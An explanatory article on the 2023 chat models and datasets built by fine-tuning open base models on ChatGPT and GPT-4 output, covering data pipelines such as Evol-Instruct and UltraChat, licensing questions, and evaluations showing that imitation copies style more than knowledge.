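# Koala, WizardLM, UltraChat and the other 2023 chat models trained on ChatGPT's outputs

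## What were these models, and on what terms were they released?

In 2023 many university labs, start-ups and volunteers built inexpensive chat models by taking a downloadable language model and training it further on text written by ChatGPT or OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. These models included Koala, GPT4All, WizardLM, OpenHermes and Zephyr. The same movement produced the datasets UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Early groups published costs ranging from under $100 to roughly $5,000.

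A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. If a user types in a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The dataset they use, called an instruction dataset, is a list of prompts (what a user asks), each paired with a good response.

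Having people write the responses is slow and expensive, so the 2023 groups used a stronger model to write most of them. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. These groups had access only to the teacher's text, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 are proprietary models. Outsiders can query them, but OpenAI keeps their training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. The students were open-weight models, whose weights other people can download, run and fine-tune.

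### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Nearly all the student models in the first months were built on LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta offered to researchers in February 2023. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) lists four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (weights). Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size. It also mentioned that fine-tuning on instructions gave promising results, but left that for future work, which others did before Meta.

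In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford simplified an existing method, self-instruct, and made it much cheaper. They showed text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, examples from a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had it write and answer similar instructions. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500 in fees. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and cost under $100.

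Alpaca's prompts were mostly machine-generated, but Vicuna, which a team from Berkeley and four other universities released on 30 March, used real people's requests. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the team gathered about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. The team filtered out inappropriate or poor ones, split long ones to fit the model's context, and trained the model only on the chatbot's side of each exchange. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The team tested Vicuna using GPT-4 as a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. It published the weights but not the conversations.

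These are the best-documented releases of the first five weeks or so:

| Model | Date (2023) | Base model | Teacher | Source of prompts | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | LLaMA 7B | text-davinci-003 | Model-written, from 175 human examples | 52,000 pairs |
| GPT4All | Late March | LLaMA 7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Public datasets | 437,605 pairs |
| Vicuna | 30 March | LLaMA 7B and 13B | ChatGPT | ShareGPT users | About 70,000 conversations |
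| Koala | 3 April | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT, some text-davinci-003 | ShareGPT users, HC3, open datasets | About 470,000 examples, many of them human-written or human-rated |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 6 April | LLaMA 7B | GPT-4 | Alpaca's prompts | 52,000 pairs |
| GPT4All-J | April | GPT-J 6B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Public datasets, creative-writing templates | About 800,000 pairs |

Later projects relied more heavily on the teacher model. WizardLM's method, Evol-Instruct, had ChatGPT rewrite simple prompts into harder ones. UltraChat consists of whole conversations generated by ChatGPT, and UltraFeedback adds ratings by GPT-4. OpenHermes and Zephyr used collections like these. The datasets also grew. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of fine-tuning data, lists about 213,000 dialogues in the Evol-Instruct collection and 1,468,000 in UltraChat.

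### Making the data

Koala came from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) suspected that a small model could come close to the large proprietary ones if its training data were chosen carefully, and they preferred a small, good dataset to everything they could scrape. They too used ShareGPT, collecting around 60,000 dialogues. About 30,000 remained after they removed duplicate user queries and non-English dialogues.

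Geng and colleagues also added HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, which contains around 60,000 human answers and 27,000 ChatGPT answers to about 24,000 questions. They classify it as distillation data, which is only partly right because they trained on the human answers too.

The rest of Koala's data came from open datasets. It included all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples and about 30,000 selected from Open Instruction Generalist, a collection by the group LAION. The selected examples were school mathematics, songs based on poems, and dialogue based on the plots of books and films. Koala's data also included three sets of preference data, which recorded which of several responses to a prompt people judged better. These contained about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness, 20,000 from OpenAI's WebGPT project, and 93,000 from OpenAI's work on summaries.

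Plain fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything in its dataset, which is a problem with preference data because people rejected half the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the rejected responses when training Koala, but marked each preferred response with a phrase such as "a helpful answer" and each rejected one with "an unhelpful answer". The model's responses therefore came to depend on the marker as well as the prompt. The team gave all unrated data the positive marker. When they tested the finished model, they always supplied the positive marker to steer it towards the kind of answer people had preferred. The method, which they credit to earlier researchers, is attractive because it needs no second model or reinforcement learning.

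Training for two passes over the data took six hours on a single server with eight A100s. Such a run costs less than $100 on preemptible cloud machines, which the provider may take back at any moment. That figure excludes the data, which cost the team little because ShareGPT's users, Stanford, Anthropic and OpenAI had already spent the money or time to produce it.

The company Nomic AI bought its data instead. *GPT4All*, the project's first technical report (by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues), describes collecting roughly a million prompt-response pairs between 20 and 26 March 2023 from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a ChatGPT model that programmers could pay to use through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The prompts came from three public sources: another part of LAION's collection, coding questions from Stack Overflow, and P3, a large pool of prompts built for earlier instruction-tuning research.

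The team then discarded more than half of the data. It used Atlas, a Nomic tool that maps large text collections with similar items close together, to remove every pair where GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed to respond or had produced malformed output. That left 806,199 pairs. It then dropped all of P3, whose prompts resembled one another and drew short, similar answers, leaving 437,605. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023), a later history of the project, reports that many of the P3 answers were a single word. It also lists refusals among the discarded material. So the larger cut, nearly 370,000 pairs, removed mostly well-formed but dull answers. That seems sensible for a chatbot, since a student model trained on one-word answers will tend to give them.

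The work took about four days and cost $500 in OpenAI fees and $800 in rented chips, including failed runs. The final run alone took about eight hours and cost about $100. Nomic kept the cost down by using LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Nomic also released a compressed version that ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics chip. The project's code page gained more than 20,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in a week, and Anand and colleagues attributed its fast growth to this ease of access.

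Koala and GPT4All each changed the prompts, the teacher and the amount of data together, so neither comparison could isolate the teacher's effect. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research ran a cleaner experiment in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. They kept Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and had GPT-4 answer each of them once, in at most 512 tokens (pieces of words). They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was also Alpaca's base model, on Alpaca's training schedule. The new model differed from Alpaca in which model had written the training answers, and GPT-4's answers tended to be longer. People usually call the dataset Alpaca-GPT4.

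The same team had ChatGPT translate the prompts into Chinese and GPT-4 answer them again in that language. It also made preference data without human raters. As Peng and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 10 to its own responses, to those of GPT-3.5 and to those of an older open model called OPT-IML. From the scores they trained a reward model, a separate model that assigns a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to a response *y* to a prompt *x*. For each pair in which GPT-4 had scored *y*₁ above *y*₂, training pushes up

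log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows as the gap between the two rewards widens, so the reward model learns to reproduce GPT-4's ranking. Peng and colleagues used it only to rank five finished answers to the same question, and left training the chatbot with it for later. Zephyr's makers would skip the reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts the chatbot itself and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

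### Licences and contracts

Stanford barred all commercial use of Alpaca, and Taori and colleagues gave three reasons: LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms of use, and the lack of adequate safety measures. LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms also appear in the notices for Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All.

Meta released LLaMA's code under a GNU general public licence, which allows commercial use, but licensed the weights for research only. People confused the two at the time; Nomic referred to a "non-commercial GPL license", which is close to a contradiction. Someone had leaked the weights on BitTorrent days before GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so in practice anybody could get them, but the leak gave nobody permission to use them. Koala's developers avoided redistributing LLaMA's weights by posting only the difference between those weights and Koala's on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and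 datasets. Users needed a copy of LLaMA to reconstruct Koala, and could use it only for academic research.

OpenAI's terms, as quoted by Mahari and colleagues, did not allow customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". This contractual restriction on the data applied whichever base model a customer fine-tuned.

Nomic's users wanted a model for their businesses, so the team built GPT4All-J by repeating its procedure on GPT-J, an older base model under the permissive Apache 2 licence. It enlarged the dataset to about 800,000 examples, partly with poems, raps and short stories, because earlier versions had tended to discuss how they would write a poem instead of writing one. In *GPT4All-J*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues released the new weights under Apache 2 as well, and in the same paragraph warned that the training data came from GPT-3.5-Turbo,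 whose terms prohibit models that "compete commercially with OpenAI". The word "commercially" is their interpretation, since the clause that Mahari and colleagues quote does not contain it and on its face also covers free competitors.

The freer licence also meant lower quality. GPT4All-J did not outperform the other prominent open models, and Nomic went back to LLaMA for its next model, Snoozy. Meta removed most of the licensing problem with base models in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use, but OpenAI's clause remained in place.

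It is much less certain whom that clause binds. Stanford and Nomic queried OpenAI's models themselves and so had agreed to the terms. But the Vicuna team collected conversations that other people had held with ChatGPT, and someone who downloads Alpaca's file may never have dealt with OpenAI. Mahari and colleagues, who include lawyers as well as machine-learning researchers, report that it is disputed whether the clause binds such third parties. They reason that publishing a dataset does not in itself compete with OpenAI, but that the publisher can foresee others using it to build competitors. American copyright law has doctrines of indirect liability for somewhat similar cases, but whether they apply depends mainly on whether OpenAI has a copyright interest in its models' outputs. If it has none, OpenAI might still sue the publisher for breach of contract, but would have a harder time suing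 anyone downstream. Despite this uncertainty, the Vicuna and Koala teams both declared their demos subject to OpenAI's terms.

Many people who used these datasets would not have known there was a question about their terms. The auditors traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets and found that 69 to 72 percent had no licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers usually look. They reduced that share to about 30 percent by checking what the creators had written. More than a quarter of the datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face had a licence label that was too permissive, often, it seems, because an uploader had mistaken the code's licence for the data's. About 12 percent of the datasets contained annotations from OpenAI's models. Mahari and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a programming model related to WizardLM, which was licensed for commercial use although it had been trained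 on OpenAI output.

Poor records also make test scores harder to trust. Koala's training set contains Alpaca's, and GPT4All-J's includes part of HC3. After a few rounds of such reuse, it is hard to rule out contamination, where a test's questions appear in the training data and make the model's score misleading.

Distillation is still not illegal in late 2026. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that OpenAI still restricts the use of its output for competing models, with exceptions, while Anthropic requires permission. In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in violation of such terms, though they accept distillation as a legitimate research technique (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based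 Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as standard practice, and told their American counterparts they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

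## How did ChatGPT and GPT-4 write the prompts, conversations and ratings?

Alpaca's prompts were mostly easy, and the ones people posted on ShareGPT were only somewhat harder. A team from Microsoft and Peking University thought student models were held back because they had few difficult requests to learn from. Hiring people to write harder ones did not look promising because, as the *WizardLM* preprint (2023) argues, few annotators are experts, complex prompts take a lot of mental effort, and people get tired. The team instead had ChatGPT write them, using a method called Evol-Instruct.

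### Evol-Instruct: making prompts harder

In the published version of *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) start with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and put them through four rounds of rewriting. In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting instructions at random for each prompt and sends the two together to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Five of the instructions make the prompt harder, and the other replaces it with a new one. Xu and colleagues illustrate them with a tree of prompts that grows from "1+1=?":

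| Instruction | What ChatGPT has to do | Example from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more requirement | "How to prove 1 + 1 = 2 in the Goldbach Conjecture?" |
| Deepen | Increase the depth and breadth of the question | "In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2?" |
| Make concrete | Replace general concepts with specific ones | A question about adding a banana to an apple and counting the fruit |
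| Add reasoning steps | Ask for reasoning in several steps | Solve *x*³ + 2*x* + 3 = 7 |
| Complicate the input | Add a formula, table, code or other data | 1/(√2 + 4²) = ? |
| Invent a rarer prompt | Write a new prompt in the same domain, about as long and as hard | "What is the speed of light in a vacuum?" |

Later rewrites build on earlier ones. The formula becomes Python code that picks a random number and puts it into a similar formula. The speed of light leads to a question about how physicists measure and define it, and to a table to fill in with its speed in air, water and glass. One branch that starts from "1+1=?" ends up at the role of chlorophyll in photosynthesis.

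To make a prompt harder, Xu and colleagues told ChatGPT to write a version that systems such as ChatGPT would find "a bit harder to handle" but that people could still understand and answer. Most of the instructions for this also let ChatGPT add only 10 to 20 words. The team wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they believed that a dataset full of extremely complex prompts would make the student generalise less well. The limit also stops ChatGPT from making a prompt harder simply by making it longer, since four such rewrites can add at most 80 words. The instruction to complicate the input has no such limit, and the added data may run to dozens of lines. It was also the only instruction for which the team had to give ChatGPT worked examples. In one, a vague remark about PHP code becomes a full question that includes the code and the XML file it reads.

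ChatGPT then answers each new prompt. The pipeline discards the rewrite if any of these four things happens:

- ChatGPT compares the old and new prompts and judges that they have the same requirements, depth and breadth.
- The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which usually means that ChatGPT struggled with the prompt.
- The answer contains nothing but punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").
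- The new prompt copies phrases from the rewriting instruction, such as "given prompt".

After a failure, the old prompt goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

None of these rules checks whether the question makes sense or the answer is correct. The tree includes the question of how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound cannot travel. If ChatGPT confidently gave a number, the pair could pass all four rules, and the student would learn to give the same wrong answer.

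The run made three calls to ChatGPT per prompt in each of four rounds, or 52,000 × 4 × 3 = 624,000 calls in total. Xu and colleagues don't say what the three calls were, but one to rewrite the prompt, one to answer the new version and one to compare the two versions would account for them. The run produced about 250,000 examples. Without any failures, four rounds would have produced 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 prompts including Alpaca's originals. If the 250,000 includes the originals, the filters removed only about one rewrite in twenty.

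In each round, ChatGPT has a 1/6 chance of replacing a prompt with a new one; otherwise it makes the prompt harder. If no rewrite fails, (5/6)⁴ of the prompts, or about 48 percent, go through all four rounds without being replaced. So only about half the prompts in the final round are harder versions of Alpaca prompts, and the rest come from new prompts, which add variety.

To check that the prompts had really become harder, the team took a sample of 600 and had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and five people rate their difficulty from 1 to 10:

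| Rater | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.15 | 4.55 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 4.63 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.31 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |

People, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all ranked the datasets in the same order of difficulty. After one round, the prompts were already rated harder than ShareGPT's, and that round accounted for well over half of the total increase. The human ratings matter most here because ChatGPT wrote the prompts and might have overrated their difficulty, but its ratings were close to the human ones. GPT-4 rated the later rounds noticeably easier than people did.

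Xu and colleagues trained WizardLM on 70,000 examples drawn at random from the full set, to match the amount of data behind Vicuna. They also tested variations of the recipe by training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each and averaging its scores on nine benchmarks. The standard recipe averaged 59.0, compared with 43.4 for an Alpaca they retrained on 70,000 prompts that ChatGPT had answered but not rewritten. Starting from ShareGPT's prompts raised the average to 61.9 but lowered the score on school mathematics. They attributed the lower score to a shortage of mathematics in ShareGPT, where it made up 4.3 percent of a sample of prompts, compared with 11.8 percent in Alpaca. When they replaced ChatGPT with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the average fell to 56.3. That is still far above the retrained Alpaca's average, so the method does not depend on ChatGPT.

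### UltraChat: two copies of ChatGPT in conversation

Each Evol-Instruct example is a single question and answer, whereas people using a chatbot ask follow-up questions. Vicuna's ShareGPT data included conversations with follow-ups, but they came from real users. A group centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing built UltraChat, a much larger collection with no human queries, partly to protect privacy. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it.

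The easiest way to produce a conversation is to ask ChatGPT to write both sides at once, like a script. Ding and colleagues found these scripts satisfactory but not very informative. In one about the benefits and risks of coffee, the assistant answers the opening question in three sentences, and the user then asks how much coffee counts as moderate. The group got a fuller conversation from the same opening line by running two instances of ChatGPT, one as the user and the other as the assistant. In that conversation, the assistant lists five benefits, five risks and seven tips, and the user complains of feeling jittery after a morning coffee. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's use of human feedback to improve how ChatGPT answers users, which they think helps little when the model is writing a script.

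The opening line sets the topic of the whole conversation, so the group put most of its effort into varying these lines. It divided them into three sectors.

For "Questions about the World", ChatGPT proposed 30 broad topics, such as technology, food and spirituality, and then 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It wrote 10 questions per subtopic and 10 more based on each of those, for a total of at most 165,000. The group also took the 10,000 entities (people, places and things in the Wikidata database) that Wikipedia articles mention most often. For each entity, ChatGPT wrote 5 basic questions, 10 more specific ones and 20 about related subjects. The group filtered and sampled the combined pool down to about 500,000 opening lines, at least two-thirds of which must have come from the entities.

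"Creation and Writing" covers 20 kinds of text, including emails, poems, legal contracts and computer programs. ChatGPT wrote requests for each kind, then made about 80 percent of them more detailed.

In "Assistance on Existing Materials", the user supplies a passage and asks the assistant to summarise, translate or rewrite it, or to answer questions about it. The passages came from C4, a large collection of web text, and the group sorted them into the same 20 kinds by keywords in their web addresses. ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each passage. Ding and colleagues report 10,000 passages and 500,000 opening lines in their preprint, but five instructions for each of 10,000 passages would give only 50,000. The published version has 100,000 passages, which matches the total of 500,000.

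Once the opening lines were ready, the two instances took turns for three to seven rounds. When the one playing the user received only the conversation so far, it tended to start answering like an assistant, presumably because OpenAI had trained it to be one. Ding and colleagues call this "role confounding". To counter it, they explicitly instructed the simulated user to adopt various personalities. In the writing sector, they also kept reminding it that the purpose was to produce and improve a piece of text. Afterwards they removed excessive politeness, such as a "Thank you" from the user and the "You're welcome" that followed.

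UltraChat contains 1,468,352 conversations and more than two billion tokens. The average conversation has 3.8 turns (a user's message and the reply) and 1,467 tokens, while the average Alpaca example has 91 tokens. The first model trained on UltraChat, called UltraLLaMA in the preprint and UltraLM in the published paper, used 128 A100 chips, compared with eight for Koala.

The group also had trained annotators check 500 of the conversations, with two people rating each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant's replies averaged 0.96 for helpfulness, 0.99 for honesty and 1.00 for harmlessness. Helpfulness was lowest, at 0.89, in the sector on existing materials, because the simulated user often asked for information that the passage did not contain. The honesty score is less reassuring than it looks because annotators could skip conversations that needed expert knowledge or were hard to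 verify, where errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the rater

Evol-Instruct and UltraChat give a student model answers to imitate, but do not show it how a good answer differs from a poor one. Preference data does, but collecting it from people is expensive, and the public datasets were small or limited to particular tasks such as summarising. Peng and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to score answers to Alpaca's prompts. Several of UltraChat's creators, working with others, extended this approach in *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024).

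UltraFeedback took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. Most of the others came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. The rest came from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, which test whether models state falsehoods or accept false premises.

For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write a response. The pool included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and several of the 2023 student models, such as Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and UltraLM. Weak models were useful because a reward model learns little from comparing responses that are equally good. The team also included several sizes of the same model where it could. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style, so if every model in a family were good, a reward model might learn to recognise the style instead of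 the quality. With large and small versions in the pool, the same style appears in both good and bad responses.

To vary the responses further, the team put a short instruction in front of each request. One instruction was to admit uncertainty, and another was to finish with the model's confidence as a percentage. The team wrote an example instruction for each quality it wanted to encourage and had GPT-4 write ten more like it.

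GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 responses. A judge model's scores can be erratic, since it may interpret "good" differently from one request to the next, or score the same answer differently on a second run. Cui and colleagues took four precautions:

- GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, so that it did not have to weigh them against one another. Honesty here means expressing doubt where the model is unsure.
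- Each quality had a written scale from 1 to 5. For instruction-following, 1 means that the response is irrelevant and 5 that it meets every requirement.
- GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together and scored them at the same time, which made it easier to apply one standard to all of them.
- It had to explain each score with reference to the written scale.

The last precaution works best if the explanation comes first, because an explanation written after a score cannot influence it. Cui and colleagues intended that order, but in the example they print, about when to take vitamin D supplements, most of the scores come before the explanations. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to Falcon-40B's two-sentence response and a 5 to much longer ones from Llama 2 and UltraLM. It gave its own response a 4, with the explanation that more detail was needed. In this example, then, GPT-4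 favoured longer responses but not its own.

In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response. It had to act as a teacher, point out weaknesses and suggest improvements without giving away the correct answer, and then give an overall score from 1 to 10. With four scores and a critique for every response, the dataset contains well over a million pieces of feedback.

### How well did the ratings match human preferences?

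The team tested the ratings by training a reward model, UltraRM, on them, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The team averaged GPT-4's four scores for each response, then paired responses to the same prompt. Four responses make six pairs, so there could have been 383,802 pairs. The team used 340,025, presumably because it left out ties.

Training used the same formula as Peng and colleagues' reward model, but subtracted a margin from the difference between the two rewards before applying σ. The margin reflects the gap between the two average scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a clear win requires a bigger difference in reward than a narrow one. For example, when the rewards differ by 1, a margin of 0.8 lowers the output of σ from 0.73 to 0.55, so training pushes harder to widen the difference.

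The main version of UltraRM also learned from about 410,000 human comparisons in three other datasets: Anthropic's on helpfulness, OpenAI's on summaries, and Stanford's SHP, which is based on votes in online communities. The test was to predict which of two responses people had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Reward model | Anthropic | WebGPT | Summaries | SHP | Average |
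|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, main version | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback alone | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Main version, but with GPT-4's overall scores | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| Ziya, an earlier open model | 61.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

The 66.8 percent average is the most informative, because that version was trained only on GPT-4's ratings and still predicted human choices better than Ziya did. Adding human data raised the average by 4.2 points, but almost all of the gain came on the three datasets that contributed training examples. On WebGPT, which contributed none, the gain was 0.1 points.

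Replacing the four separate scores with GPT-4's single overall score lowered performance on WebGPT by 3.2 points and had little effect elsewhere. Cui and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the separate scores may be more precise, and GPT-4 gave them while comparing the four responses side by side. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

People often disagree about such comparisons too, so an accuracy of about 70 percent is not as low as it may seem. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, so that chance agreement was 33 percent. Any two students agreed on 55 to 58 percent of the pairs. On average, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 percent of the time, about as often as another student did, and it agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6 percent of the time.

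A reward model can also improve a chatbot's answers without further training, by choosing the best of several. The team had UltraLM write 16 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. UltraLM won 76.5 percent of the comparisons with a single answer and 91.5 percent when UltraRM picked the best of the 16. Some of that gain may reflect the kinds of answers GPT-4 in particular rates highly, since UltraRM was trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 also judged the comparisons.

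## How close did the models come to ChatGPT?

In 2023, human raters and judge models that compared answers often rated the best student models nearly as good as ChatGPT. Tests with fixed correct answers showed a much wider gap. Much of the dispute over distillation was about which kind of evaluation to trust.

### The favourable results

For their April 2023 post on Koala, Geng and colleagues had about 100 crowd workers compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They used two sets of 180 prompts, one from Alpaca's tests and the other made up of real requests that people had posted online. They left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably review the answers. Koala matched or beat ChatGPT in over half the comparisons. It did about as well as Alpaca on Alpaca's prompts, and matched or beat it in 70 percent of comparisons on the real requests,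 though the team pointed out that those requests resembled Koala's training data.

The team also trained a version on the ShareGPT and HC3 data alone. Raters slightly preferred it to the full Koala, which was trained on the same data plus about twice as much open data. The difference may have been noise, but the extra data didn't help much. Geng and colleagues suggested that curating good datasets might improve open models more than making them bigger.

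Xu and colleagues reported a more mixed result for the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM in their 2023 preprint. Ten annotators compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 218 prompts. They preferred WizardLM 28.0 percent of the time and ChatGPT 40.8 percent, and the rest were ties. But on prompts with a difficulty of 8 or more out of 10, they preferred WizardLM 42.9 percent of the time and ChatGPT 35.0 percent.

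That lead attracted attention, but it comes from only part of a small test set, and GPT-4's judgments on the hard prompts contradicted it. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to people's preference for neat formatting. If they are right, the human ratings are weak evidence that WizardLM solved hard problems better. In the main text of the 2024 version, which covers a 13-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues claim a clear win with human raters only over Alpaca and Vicuna.

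UltraLLaMA, the model trained on UltraChat, came closest to ChatGPT in reported scores. In their May 2023 preprint, Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT score each answer from 1 to 10 on an existing set of Vicuna test questions and about 300 new ones written by GPT-4. UltraLLaMA averaged 9.02 and ChatGPT 9.12. But Alpaca, a much weaker model, averaged 8.60, so the scores hardly separated good models from mediocre ones. Many of the questions were easy, such as what the freezing point of water is in Fahrenheit. The gap between UltraLLaMA and ChatGPT was widest in reasoning, where they scored 8.87 and 9.63.

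Ding and colleagues say their judging instructions put correctness first, but in the instructions they print, they ask ChatGPT to rate quality, helpfulness, level of detail and harmlessness, and never mention correctness. A fluent, detailed answer with a mistake in it could therefore score well, particularly if ChatGPT did not notice it. The team acknowledged that ChatGPT was a less reliable judge than GPT-4.

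### The "false promise" study

Less than two months after releasing Koala, its makers had become much more sceptical about imitating ChatGPT. The whole team worked with Charlie Snell, also of Berkeley, on *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) to measure what student models learn from ChatGPT's text. They fine-tuned the two smallest LLaMA models and the older GPT-2 on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Their main dataset covered whatever people asked ChatGPT, and combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, the ChatGPT answers from HC3 and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord.

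At first the results looked as good as Koala's. The team showed 255 prompts to 71 crowd workers, collected three ratings for each and used the majority rating. About 70 percent of the best student model's answers were rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding training data soon stopped raising the ratings, but using a larger base model kept raising them. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

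The team then ran tests with fixed answers: MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and Natural Questions (questions about facts found in Wikipedia). Training on the broad dataset didn't improve the students' scores on any of them. For comparison, the team made a narrow dataset by giving ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions and having it write 6,000 similar questions with answers. Training on this dataset greatly improved the students' scores on Natural Questions.

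A year later, the published version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added a test on summarising news, with its own narrow dataset of summaries by ChatGPT. The score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
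| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The fall from 17 to 10 on Natural Questions may mostly reflect the format of the answers rather than forgetting. The benchmark accepts only an exact match, such as "Frank Sinatra", and a model trained on conversations tends to answer in sentences. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

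Format probably also explains much of the gain from the narrow dataset, which trained the students to answer in a few words. A set of 6,000 questions cannot contain many of the facts in the test, so LLaMA must already have learned most of the answers it now got right. This fits the view, which the team shares, that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge from its original training.

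Training on the broad data closed more than a third of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT on news summaries, although Gudibande and colleagues call the improvement slight. They also softened their conclusion, from calling imitation "a false promise" in the 2023 abstract to acknowledging in the 2024 abstract that it can be useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

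### Why raters missed the gap

To find out why people liked the students so much, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13-billion-parameter student's answers matched ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so they also compared two of them to get a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second answer from ChatGPT |
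|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitating model learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone from only 20 million tokens, and with 150 million it was close to the ceiling on every measure of style. Its knowledge did not improve in the same way.

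One of the team's examples is a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT and the student both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong and included the claim that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it uses no critic. A crowd worker who had never heard of either method could have judged the answers on little besides tone and layout.

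Geng and colleagues had noticed in April that Koala stated falsehoods confidently. They suggested that small models might pick up the confident style of large ones before becoming as factual.

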